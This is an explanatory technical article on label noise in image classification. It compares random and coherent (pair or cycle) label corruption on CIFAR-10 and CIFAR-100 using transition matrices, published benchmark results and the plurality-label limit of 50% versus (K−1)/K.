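# Why coherent label corruption hurts classifiers more than random label noise

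## Random and coherent label corruption defined

Label corruption is the presence of wrong class labels in a classifier's training data. Its effect depends on how the wrong labels are distributed among the classes. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) tested the effect of mislabeling half the training images in the CIFAR-10 image collection. Accuracy was 85% when the wrong labels were chosen at random from the other classes, and 41% when all the mislabeled images in a class were given the same wrong label.

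A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which compute one score per class. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving K positive numbers that add up to one and can serve as probabilities. During training, a loss function computes a penalty for each prediction. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the example's label. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty, which is calculated the same way whether or not the labels are correct.

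Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network assigns the highest probability to the true class. In these experiments, the researchers corrupt the training labels but not the test labels, so a fall in accuracy measures how much worse the network has learned the true classes.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Each of its ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) has 5,000 training images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. Its classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as aquatic mammals (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale). Researchers treat the original labels in both datasets as correct and corrupt some of them by a known rule, so they can state exactly how many are wrong.

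### Corruption rate and transition matrix

Every training example has a clean label, which is its true class, and an observed label, which is its class in the training set. The corruption rate η is the fraction of training examples whose clean and observed labels differ.

That number doesn't specify which incorrect labels the examples receive, but the transition matrix T does. In this K×K table, the entry T_ij is the probability that an example of class i has the observed label j. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities that examples of each class keep their correct label. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) based a widely used repair method on this table in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, and many later papers use it to describe their artificial label errors.

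Under random corruption, each corrupted label is a uniform draw from the K−1 wrong classes. Benchmarks call this symmetric or uniform noise. With four classes, T looks like this:

| Clean class | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 | Observed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1−η | η/3 | η/3 | η/3 |
| 2 | η/3 | 1−η | η/3 | η/3 |
| 3 | η/3 | η/3 | 1−η | η/3 |
| 4 | η/3 | η/3 | η/3 | 1−η |

Under coherent corruption, all the corrupted labels of a class go to one fixed wrong class. Papers call this structured noise, flip noise or pair flip. When it affects every class equally and no two classes share a target, T = (1−η)I + ηP. Here I is the identity matrix and P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and each column and, in this case, none on the diagonal. If P sends each class to the next one, the table becomes:

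| Clean class | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 | Observed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1−η | η | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1−η | η | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1−η | η |
| 4 | η | 0 | 0 | 1−η |

At η = 0.3, an image of class 1 keeps its label with probability 0.7 in both tables. Random corruption splits the remaining 0.3 equally among the three wrong classes, giving each 0.1, while coherent corruption assigns all of it to one wrong class. With ten classes, random corruption gives each wrong class about 0.033, and with a hundred, about 0.003. With two classes, the two kinds of corruption are identical because there is only one wrong class.

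A row of T is also the observed-label distribution for an image whose true class is beyond doubt. It gives the probability of each label the image might carry after corruption. The plurality label is the most frequent observed label among similar images. The margin is the probability of the clean label minus the probability of the most common wrong label. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with five classes. Coherent corruption at 45% leaves the clean label 10 points ahead (55 against 45), while random corruption at 50% leaves it 37.5 points ahead (50 against 12.5), although the second training set contains more wrong labels.

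The permutation P can be, for example, a cycle or a mutual swap. In a cycle, class y becomes class y+1 and the last class becomes the first, as in the table above. Peng and Jin used this rule. In a mutual swap, two classes exchange labels. The distinction matters most near η = 0.5. If half the cats are labeled "dog" and half the dogs are labeled "cat", both classes have the same observed-label distribution, and no amount of data is enough to tell which is which. In a cycle at the same rate, class 1 splits between labels 1 and 2 while class 2 splits between labels 2 and 3, so their observed-label distributions still differ.

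### Neighbouring kinds of corruption

Many papers use "asymmetric" or "class-dependent" for any T whose errors depend on the clean class, which includes coherent corruption but also many other rules. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) uses two rules that fall between random and coherent corruption. In its hierarchical rule for CIFAR-100, a corrupted label moves to one of the four other classes in its superclass, so a mislabelled shark is labelled as an aquarium fish, a flatfish, a ray or a trout with equal probability. At a corruption rate of 50%, each of those wrong labels has a probability of 12.5%. Random corruption would give each of the 99 wrong classes about 0.5%, and coherent corruption would give one of them the full 50%. The paper's other rule spreads the errors over the five classes that a network trained on clean labels confuses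 most with the true one.

They call this last rule adversarial corruption, but it isn't poisoning in the security sense. A poisoner picks specific examples and labels to cause a specific failure. Here the classes are the hard ones, but the images that get a wrong label within each class are random. The same is true of coherent corruption as this literature uses the term. It is defined by where the wrong labels go, regardless of motive, so an attacker, a confused annotator or a bug in a lookup table could produce it.

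Errors can also depend on the individual image. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of a sports car that is more likely to get the wrong label because it resembles a classic car. No single T describes such errors, because each image would need its own.

### Fixed and redrawn corruption

Because training runs through the same images many times, label corruption can be either fixed or redrawn. With fixed corruption, the experimenter sets the wrong labels once, before training starts. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) used fixed corruption in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, relabelling a set share of the images in each class before training. With redrawn corruption, the program determines afresh whether to corrupt an image's label each time it presents the image.

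Suppose a program presents one image 200 times at η = 0.5. Under redrawn random corruption on CIFAR-10, the image comes with its clean label about 100 times and each of the nine wrong labels about 11 times. Under fixed random corruption, it has a 50% chance of carrying the same wrong label all 200 times. A network with enough capacity can memorise that label, but redrawn labels give it no fixed label to memorise. Under redrawn coherent corruption, the image comes with its clean label about 100 times and a single wrong label about 100 times.

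Peng and Jin describe their errors as introduced "dynamically", and their procedure draws a new random number each time it runs, which suggests that the corruption is redrawn. Most of the benchmark papers keep the corrupted labels fixed, so any table that lists their accuracies alongside Peng and Jin's should note the difference.

### Why the same stated rate can mean different things

Two papers can both report "40% noise" but train on different numbers of wrong labels. One cause is that some protocols draw the new label from all K classes, so the true label can be drawn again. *NLNL* (2019) calls this convention symm-inc, and calls the alternative, which excludes the true class, symm-exc. Under symm-inc, a stated rate of ρ gives an actual corruption rate of ρ(K−1)/K. On CIFAR-10, a stated 50% is therefore 45%, and a stated 80% is 72%. The difference is negligible on CIFAR-100, where 80%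 becomes 79.2%.

Whether the random draw can include the true class can change a method's results considerably. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) proposed a training procedure that separates probably clean examples from probably mislabeled ones and discards the labels of the latter. At a stated noise rate of 80% on CIFAR-10, it reached about 93% accuracy when the draw included the true class and 79.8% when it did not. On CIFAR-100 at the same stated rate, it reached about 60% under both conventions. The CIFAR-10 gap is consistent with the label proportions. With ten classes, the inclusive draw leaves 28% of labels correct and 8% in each wrong class, while the exclusive draw leaves 20% correct and 8.9% in each wrong class. At a stated 90%, the exclusive draw gives every class 10%, so the labels carry no information, but Li and colleagues still report 76% accuracy under the inclusive draw.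 *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (2019) leaves results from inclusive protocols out of its comparisons because of this difference.

The stated rate also exceeds the actual share of wrong labels when the rule changes only some of the classes. The standard asymmetric setting on CIFAR-10 comes from Patrini and colleagues, who relabelled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swapped cats and dogs. This changes labels in five of the ten classes, while automobiles, airplanes, horses, frogs and ships keep theirs. At a stated 40%, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in each affected class change label, so 10,000 of the 50,000 labels, or 20%, are wrong. The rule also unbalances the classes, because 7,000 images end up labelled "automobile" and 3,000 "truck". A permutation of all ten classes would keep every count at 5,000.

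Patrini and colleagues compared loss functions on CIFAR-10 at stated asymmetric rates of 20% and 60%, so the popular 40% rate came later. Li and colleagues chose 40% because certain classes become indistinguishable above 50%. The map of which class is relabeled as which has hardly changed. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) found only one paper with asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 that departed from it, by using a full cycle, and *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) still applies it at 20% and 40%. Few papers specify what the rate refers to. *LNL+K* (2023) does, noting that its asymmetric ratio applies within the class pairs and not overall. *AugLoss* (2022) defines the rate as the probability that any given label flips, but lists a map under which labels in half the classes never flip.

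Papers also differ in how they corrupt CIFAR-100. Patrini and colleagues relabeled some images in each class as the next class in the same superclass, so all 100 classes are affected and the stated rate is the share of all labels that are wrong. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) instead swaps labels between two randomly chosen classes in each superclass. This affects only 40 classes, so a stated rate of 40% means that 16% of all labels are wrong.

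Because these classes all have equal numbers of training images, the converted rate is the stated rate times the fraction of classes that the rule corrupts for partial rules, and the stated rate times (K−1)/K for inclusive random draws.

| Rule | Classes corrupted | Real rate at a stated 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, true class excluded | all | 40% |
| Random, true class included, CIFAR-10 | all | 36% |
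| Random, true class included, CIFAR-100 | all | 39.6% |
| Cycle through all classes, CIFAR-10 | all | 40% |
| Truck, bird, deer, cat and dog map, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | 20% |
| Cycle within superclasses, CIFAR-100 | all | 40% |
| One exchanged pair per superclass, CIFAR-100 | 40 of 100 | 16% |

Several of these rows can apply to one paper. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) includes the true class in its random draws. It also applies asymmetric noise at 40%, which makes 20% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100.

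This confusion may have reached current results tables. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) compare methods on CIFAR-10 under the heading of 40% pair noise, taking competitors' scores from published papers. They list DivideMix at 92.1%, the same figure Li and colleagues reported for the last epochs of training under 40% asymmetric noise, where only a fifth of the labels are wrong. If the other entries in the column come from a full cycle, the methods were tested at corruption rates that differ by a factor of two.

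The five-class map corrupts 40% of the labels in each affected class, so four in ten cat photographs are labeled "dog". Across all ten classes, it corrupts 20% of the labels. The five untouched classes make up half of the average accuracy, which reduces the effect of any damage to the other five. Comparing this map with random corruption at 40% therefore changes both the number of affected classes and the direction of the errors.

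Peng and Jin avoid this problem because both of their rules exclude the true class and corrupt all ten classes alike, so the 85% and the 41% correspond to the same real corruption rate. They report the ratio r of incorrect to correct data, which converts to a corruption rate of r/(1+r), so their "100:50" is 33.3% and their "100:100" is 50%.

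## What the CIFAR experiments measured

The accuracies of 85% and 41% come from two series of training runs by Peng and Jin. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the same training settings in both series. The first series used random corruption. The second used coherent corruption in a full cycle, so the label airplane became automobile, cat became deer, and truck, the last class, became airplane.

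Peng and Jin tested five corruption rates in each series. They set each rate by adding wrong labels to a constant amount of correct ones, so they multiplied the length of training by 1+r, where r is the ratio of wrong to correct labels. Their ResNet-18 trains for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on clean labels. At 50% corruption the formula gives 400 epochs, in which an image appears on average 200 times with its correct label and 200 times with a wrong one.

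Most benchmarks fix the length of training instead, so wrong labels displace correct ones. Peng and Jin compared the two designs for image classifiers only on ImageNet-1000, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and only with random corruption. With half the labels wrong, accuracy was 74.8% when training was doubled and 71.1% when it was the normal length, compared with 73.8% on clean labels. The extra training therefore makes corruption look milder than it would in an ordinary benchmark. But it applies equally to both CIFAR series, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

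The table gives test accuracy in percent. The "repeat" column comes from a second set of CIFAR-10 runs with random corruption.

| Correct : wrong (corruption rate) | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 random, repeat | CIFAR-10 coherent | CIFAR-100 random | CIFAR-100 coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 (0%) | 95.30 | 93.85 | 94.17 | 78.96 | 75.54 |
| 100:10 (9.1%) | 95.11 | 94.08 | 94.15 | 77.33 | 75.83 |
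| 100:30 (23.1%) | 90.18 | 92.11 | 91.28 | 67.68 | 74.05 |
| 100:50 (33.3%) | 89.19 | 87.96 | 87.99 | 63.71 | 62.44 |
| 100:100 (50%) | 85.35 | 86.28 | 40.72 | 61.65 | 33.39 |

On CIFAR-10, coherent and random corruption are indistinguishable at the four tested rates up to 33.3%, where the coherent score always lies between the two random-noise scores. At 50%, the coherent score is about 45 points below both. This is the only tested rate that shows a collapse, although Peng and Jin write that performance under structured noise "collapses at higher ratios".

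On CIFAR-100, the type of corruption that gives higher accuracy changes twice as the corruption rate rises. Accuracy is higher under random corruption at 9.1%, higher under coherent corruption by 6.4 points at 23.1%, and higher under random corruption again by 1.3 points at 33.3% and 28.3 points at 50%. The scores are close at 33.3% because the two curves cross near that rate. Between 23.1% and 33.3%, accuracy falls by 11.6 points under coherent corruption and by 4.0 points under random corruption, so the steep part of the coherent curve may already have begun by 33.3%.

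### The scores at 50%

A score of 40.72% is about four times the rate of random guessing on ten classes, and 33.39% is about 33 times the rate on a hundred, so these networks had learned a great deal about the images. At this corruption rate, the correct label and one wrong label are equally common for every class, so even a network that recognises the class perfectly has no basis for choosing the correct label.

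If the network identified the right pair of labels as often as a cleanly trained network finds the right class, then picked one of the two at random, it would score half the clean accuracy, which is 47.1% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on CIFAR-100. The actual scores under coherent corruption are 6.4 and 4.4 points lower. Part of this shortfall could be ordinary damage from training on bad labels. Halving the accuracies under random corruption at the same rate gives 42.7% and 30.8%, and the coherent score is below that figure on CIFAR-10 but above it on CIFAR-100.

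The network may also favour one label for a whole class. Each class contributes up to ten points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a network that labelled four classes correctly and gave the other six the next class's label would score about 38%, and one that labelled five correctly would score about 47%. Peng and Jin report only overall accuracy for the coherent runs, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Counting how often the network labelled cats as "cat", "deer" or something else would distinguish between them.

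The coin-toss reading also explains why the gap differs between the two datasets. Under coherent corruption at 50%, the network keeps 43% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100. Under random corruption, it keeps 90% and 78%. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-100 mainly because random corruption does more damage there, and because clean accuracy is lower.

### Baselines, repeats and redrawn labels

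No labels change at 100:0, so the two series should start at the same value, but they differ by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on CIFAR-100. The repeated CIFAR-10 runs differ from the first ones by 0.9 to 1.9 points, so the 1.1-point difference is within ordinary variation between runs. CIFAR-100 has no repeated runs, and because its two clean runs differ by 3.4 points, small differences elsewhere in those columns are weak evidence. Peng and Jin give no error bars and report no repeat of the coherent runs on either dataset. The gap at 50% is more than 20 times the largest difference between repeated runs, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

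At 23.1% corruption, accuracy was higher under coherent corruption than under random corruption. On CIFAR-10 this advantage disappears if the repeat replaces the first random run. On CIFAR-100 it is larger, at 6.4 points, and the baselines don't explain it, because the coherent series started lower. Accuracy there fell from its baseline by 11.3 points under random corruption and by 1.5 under coherent corruption. The 6.4-point lead is more than three times the largest difference between repeated CIFAR-10 runs, but it could still be partly chance, because there was no repeat on CIFAR-100.

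Peng and Jin ran the repeat for a different purpose, to check whether the network still predicts each class about equally often. Under random corruption it does. At 50% corruption, reassigning about 77 of the 10,000 test predictions would make the class counts match the true ones exactly. This check would not detect the coherent failure. If half of every class moves to the next class in a full cycle, each class gains as many predictions as it loses, so the counts stay level while accuracy halves.

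How to interpret all of these scores also depends on whether the program redrew the wrong labels during training, as the paper's wording suggests. The pseudocode for images would redraw a label if called each time the image is loaded, but would keep it fixed if called only once beforehand, and the paper doesn't specify which. The matching procedure for text corrupts each batch as it samples it, which suggests redrawing. The accuracy is also evidence of redrawing, because a ResNet-18 trained for 400 epochs on fixed labels, half of them random, would normally memorise many of the random ones and end far below 85%.

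In the ImageNet-1000 runs of normal length, Peng and Jin report a training accuracy of 66.9% with half the labels wrong, which is harder to explain if the labels were redrawn. A network can't match freshly drawn labels of that kind much more than half the time, because it can't predict which ones will be wrong. Either Peng and Jin scored the training images against their clean labels, or the labels in those runs were fixed and the network had memorised some of them. Redrawing is still the more likely explanation for CIFAR, but it is an inference from these clues.

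### Where the drop begins

Peng and Jin tested no rate between 33.3% and 50%, and none above 50%. Their data fit either a gradual decline that starts just above 33.3% or a sudden drop close to 50%. Other recent experiments tested rates between 33.3% and 50%, but they differ from Peng and Jin's in several ways.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the most useful experiments in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with eleven loss functions, three times each, using fixed labels, and measured accuracy after the last of 200 epochs. Their coherent rule cycles labels within superclasses, so a stated noise rate of 40% means 40% of all labels are wrong.

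The table shows three of the eleven losses. Generalised cross-entropy and NCE+VEL, one of the losses Wang and colleagues propose, both limit how much an example with an implausible label can change the network's weights during training, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise.

| Loss, CIFAR-100 | Clean | Random 20% | Coherent 20% | Random 40% | Coherent 40% | Random 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
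| Cross-entropy | 71.0 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 23.3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.1 | 62.0 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 46.3 |
| NCE+VEL | 73.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 48.3 | 58.1 |

With NCE+VEL, raising the corruption rate from 20% to 40% lowers accuracy by 4.5 points when the corruption is random and by 20.7 points when it is coherent. Coherent corruption at 40% does more harm than random corruption at 60%. Eight of the eleven losses show much the same pattern. Their accuracy is 0.4 to 3.5 points higher under random corruption than under coherent corruption at a 20% rate, and 13.6 to 19.7 points higher at 40%, when most labels are still correct.

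Plain cross-entropy shows no such gap. At 40% corruption, the coherent score is 3.5 points higher, but the random runs vary enough (a standard deviation of 2.5 points) that the two may be equal. Two of the other losses also do slightly better under coherent corruption. Random errors cut accuracy from 71% to 38% because the network has memorised many of them, and any advantage they might have had over coherent errors is gone by the last epoch.

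Together with the near tie that Peng and Jin found at 33.3%, these results suggest that the gap opens at a corruption rate between 33.3% and 40%, at least for networks that don't memorise their labels. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments, which also relabel classes differently. Peng and Jin's rule follows CIFAR-100's alphabetical class numbering, so it relabels apples as aquarium fish, while Wang and colleagues relabel beavers as dolphins. A network may be less likely to favour the correct label when the wrong one belongs to a similar-looking class, so its accuracy could drop at a lower corruption rate.

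In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a stated 40% of asymmetric noise makes only 20% of all labels wrong, because the five-class map leaves the other five classes untouched. With cross-entropy, accuracy was 73.7% under this map, slightly below the 75.3% at 20% random corruption. Comparing it instead with the 58.5% at 40% random corruption makes coherent errors look much milder than random ones. NCE+VEL reached 90.2% at 20% random corruption and 80.2% under the map. If the five untouched classes were unharmed, that ten-point difference would mean a drop of about twenty points in each of the five affected classes, where 40% of the labels are wrong. That is close to the 17-point gap for NCE+VEL on CIFAR-100.

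*CARE* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. The paper proposes a method for training on wrong labels when some classes have far more images than others. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, the baseline scored 70.8% with 40% random errors and 67.0% with 40% coherent ones. Both rules change labels in every class and never assign the true class, so the actual error rates match. However, unequal class sizes complicate the comparison because the average score depends on which classes the coherent rule pairs. If the rule relabels 40% of a large class as a small one, the mislabeled images can outnumber the small class's own images many times over, while relabeling 40% of a small class as a large one hardly affects the large class.

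The training method can matter as much as the noise rate. Fan and Li list CIFAR-100 scores, mostly taken from the original papers, for nine existing methods of learning from wrong labels at 50% random noise and 40% pair noise. For seven of the methods, the two scores are within two points of each other. The other two score much lower under pair noise, even though its rate is ten points lower. DivideMix falls from 74.2% to 52.3%, and ANNE from 78.1% to 66.4%. A large gap at 40% therefore isn't inevitable, but the size of each difference is less certain because the papers may have used different class mappings for their pair noise.

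There are fewer measurements above 50%. *Systematic Evaluation of Label Noise Effects on Accuracy and Calibration* tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a stated asymmetric noise rate of 60%. That rate corrupts 60% of all labels if the rule covers every class, and 30% under the five-class map. Accuracy fell to about 38.7%. The network was also overconfident: its confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 35 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 under random noise at the same stated rate. If each affected class has a single wrong target, a 60% rate makes the wrong label more common than the correct one, so a network that learns its labels well will be confidently wrong about those classes.

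## The rate at which the wrong label outnumbers the right one

A classifier that averages over similar images predicts the most common label among them, so mislabelled images change its prediction only when one wrong label becomes more common than the correct one. This happens at a rate of 50% for coherent corruption, which explains why accuracy falls steeply as coherent corruption approaches that rate, and at 90% for random corruption with ten classes.

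Training with cross-entropy makes a network average conflicting labels. Suppose 60% of the images that look like a certain cat are labelled "cat" and the other 40% are labelled "dog". If the network can't tell which labels are wrong, it has to give all these images the same probabilities. Probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" produce an average penalty of 0.67. Raising "cat" to 0.9 increases the average to 0.98, because the penalty on the images labelled "dog" grows by more than the penalty on the others shrinks. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the observed label proportions, so a well-fitted network outputs those proportions and gives the highest probability to the most common label.

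*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in convolutional networks, a standard type for images. On test images, networks trained with random corruption gave the true class a probability close to its share of the training labels and split the rest evenly among the other classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% coherent corruption gave most of the probability to the true class and the one wrong class it was mislabeled as.

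Drory and colleagues also compared networks with the k-nearest-neighbour method, which finds the k training images most similar to a new image and predicts their most common label. The outputs of a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels were close to the label proportions among each image's nearest neighbours. However, they chose the best-fitting k separately for each image, which makes the match look closer than it would with a single k for all images. They also stopped training early, because a network that trains for longer can memorise wrong labels, and the plurality argument doesn't apply once it has.

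### The limit and the margin

Suppose every image clearly belongs to one class, and the errors in a class spread evenly over m wrong classes. The clean label then has probability 1−η and each of the m wrong labels has probability η/m. The clean label is the most common when

1−η > η/m, which rearranges to η < m/(m+1).

Coherent corruption sends all of a class's errors to one wrong label (m = 1), so its limit is 50% however many classes there are. Random corruption spreads them evenly over all the wrong labels (m = K−1), so its limit is (K−1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. Das and Sanghavi's hierarchical rule spreads errors over the four other classes in a superclass (m = 4), so its limit is 80%. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the same limit and calls m the "spread" of the errors.

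The margin, which is the clean label's lead over the most common wrong label, is 1−η(m+1)/m. For ten classes it takes these values:

| Corruption rate η | Coherent (m = 1) | m = 2 | m = 5 | Random (m = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

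The 85% and 41% that Peng and Jin measured correspond to the row for a rate of 0.5, where the margins are 0.44 and zero. At that rate, splitting the errors between two wrong classes instead of one raises the margin from zero to 0.25, more than half the increase from spreading them over all nine.

The random margin exceeds the coherent one by η(K−2)/(K−1). With two classes the difference is zero, because the two kinds of corruption are identical. With three classes it is half of η, and with ten it is 0.89η, so further classes add little. The difference also shrinks as the corruption rate falls. At 10% corruption and ten classes, the random margin is 0.89 and the coherent margin is 0.80. The clean label is much more common than any wrong label in both cases, so an averaging network should do about equally well, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiments at corruption rates up to 33.3%.

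The two kinds of corruption differ most at rates between 50% and 90%. At these rates, given enough data, an ideal averaging network would label every image correctly under random corruption but give every image the wrong label under coherent corruption. Its accuracy under coherent corruption would therefore be close to zero, worse than guessing.

Many papers call T diagonally dominant when each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, meaning that each class's correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that when images are unambiguous, the plurality label is correct for every image if and only if T has this property. As *LiLAW* (2025) points out, the correct label can still be the most common in a class where more than half of the labels are wrong, provided that the errors spread over many classes.

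*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) uses a similar-looking condition with a different meaning. The rows of its table stand for observed labels and the columns for true classes, so a dominant diagonal means that each label is more common in its own class than in any other. Suppose 55% of cats are relabeled "dog" and no dogs are relabeled. The label "cat" is still more common among cats (45%) than among dogs (0%), and "dog" is more common among dogs (100%) than among cats (55%). The condition holds even though the most common label for cats is "dog". The two conditions coincide when all classes have the same corruption rate, under either random corruption or a full permutation.

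The comparison takes place within a row, so errors in one class shouldn't harm an unambiguous image from another. Khanal and Kanan (2021) tested this in *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?* by corrupting nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They spread the errors over many wrong classes and left each class clean in turn. Accuracy on the clean class hardly changed at any corruption rate, even when images from the other nine classes could receive its label. Accuracy on the corrupted classes began to fall at about 80% corruption on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10, both below the theoretical limit of almost 90%.

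The row comparison also assumes that errors are spread randomly across the images of a class. If they cluster on images that look alike, the wrong label can outnumber the right one among those images at a much lower overall error rate.

### Ambiguous images

Real images don't always belong clearly to one class. At CIFAR's resolution, a blurred animal may look like either a cat or a dog, and a network can be unsure even where a person would not be. If 55% of the images that look a certain way are cats and 45% are dogs, the best prediction is "cat", but its lead is only 10 percentage points before any corruption.

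Random corruption shrinks that lead without reversing it. A class with clean probability p keeps its label with probability 1−η, and receives a share η/(K−1) of the labels from all the other classes. Its observed probability is therefore

(1−η)p + (1−p)η/(K−1) = (1−ηK/(K−1))p + η/(K−1).

This has the form ap + b, with the same a and b for every class. As long as a is positive, which means η < (K−1)/K, the class with the highest clean probability also has the highest observed probability. With ten classes and 40% corruption, the image goes from 55% cat and 45% dog to 35% cat and 29% dog, with 4.4% for each of the other eight classes. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes this geometrically, with random corruption leaving the boundary between the classes in place and other matrices affecting it differently.

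*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the preserved ranking to prove a result about neural networks. If a classifier's probabilities converge on the observed-label distribution as the training set grows, its accuracy on clean labels converges on the best possible at any random corruption rate below (K−1)/K, even if the rate is unknown. Earlier work had shown that some neural networks converge in this way, including some with more weights than training examples, if the training procedure meets certain conditions. The result holds in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee good accuracy from 50,000 images.

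Coherent corruption can make the wrong label more common than the right one at rates well below 50%. Suppose labels are corrupted in a cycle at rate η, so that cats become "dog" and dogs become "frog". An ambiguous image that is a cat with probability 0.55 and a dog with probability 0.45 is labeled "cat" with probability 0.55(1−η), because dogs are never relabeled "cat". It is labeled "dog" with probability 0.45(1−η) + 0.55η, which rises with η because the image is more likely to be a cat relabeled "dog" than a dog relabeled "frog". The two probabilities are equal at η = 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15, and above that rate "dog" is the most common label.

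In a mutual swap, each class gains labels from the other as it loses its own. The observed probabilities are 0.55−0.1η for "cat" and 0.45+0.1η for "dog", which become equal only at η = 0.5. If cats become "dog" while dogs keep their labels, "dog" overtakes "cat" at about η = 0.09, even earlier than in the cycle. The table gives the corruption rate at which "dog" becomes the plurality label for images with different clean probabilities of being a cat, when the only alternative is a dog.

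| Clean probability of "cat" | One-way (cat to dog only) | Cycle (cat to dog, dog to frog) | Mutual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cycle has the opposite effect on an image that is 55% dog and 45% cat. Corrupted cat labels become "dog", which adds to the correct label's share, and "dog" stays ahead until "frog" overtakes it at a corruption rate of about 0.85. The cycle therefore moves the boundary between the two classes, and the classifier labels uncertain cats "dog" but is less likely to mistake uncertain dogs for cats.

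This early reversal requires the wrong label to belong to a class that the image resembles. Peng and Jin's cycle sends cats to "deer" and dogs to "frog", so an image divided between cat and dog keeps its plurality label until the corruption rate reaches 50%. Early reversals are more likely under the superclass cycle that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-100, and may partly explain the wide gap they found at 40%. They can also occur under the usual five-class map for CIFAR-10, which relabels trucks as automobiles but not the reverse. An image that is 55% truck and 45% automobile would change its plurality label once about 9% of trucks carried the wrong label.

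Oyen and colleagues' equation for ambiguous images does not account for this difference. They replace K with m+1 in the formula for random corruption. With m = 1, this puts the reversal at 50%, which is correct for an image divided between two classes that swap labels but not for the cycle.

Even a mutual swap can change which label is most likely for an image. Suppose an image is 40% cat, 35% horse and 25% deer, and the rule swaps cats with dogs and horses with deer. "Cat" loses labels to "dog" and gets none back, because the image has no probability of being a dog. "Horse" gets some back from "deer", so it becomes the most likely label at a corruption rate of about 17%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the only matrices that preserve the top class for every possible image are those with equal off-diagonal entries and a larger value on the diagonal. These are the matrices of random corruption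 below its limit.

Unequal corruption rates can also cause errors on ambiguous images when there are only two classes. Priebe and colleagues cite an older result in which corruption rates of α and β for the two classes multiply the lowest achievable error by 1 + 2|α−β|/(1−2max(α,β)). If 40% of cats and 20% of dogs have the wrong label, the multiplier is 3, so a lowest achievable error of 5% would become 15%. If no images are ambiguous, the lowest achievable error stays at zero.

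### Finite samples

The limit assumes that the labels around each image occur in exactly their expected proportions. A finite training set has chance variation, and a small margin is easier to overturn. Drory and colleagues worked out the effect for the nearest-neighbour method. Each of the k neighbours has an independent chance of carrying each label, and their formula adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the correct label is the most common. For coherent corruption with an odd number of neighbours, this is the binomial probability that more than half of them have the correct label:

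Q = Σ C(k,n)(1−η)^n η^(k−n), summed over n from (k+1)/2 to k.

With 25 neighbours and 40% coherent corruption, Q is 0.846, so the wrong label has a majority about 15% of the time. Under random corruption with ten classes, a wrong label equals or overtakes the correct one in about one case in 10,000. On average, 15 of the 25 neighbours have the correct label under either kind of corruption. The other ten all have the same wrong label under coherent corruption, but random corruption splits them among nine wrong classes, with about one in each.

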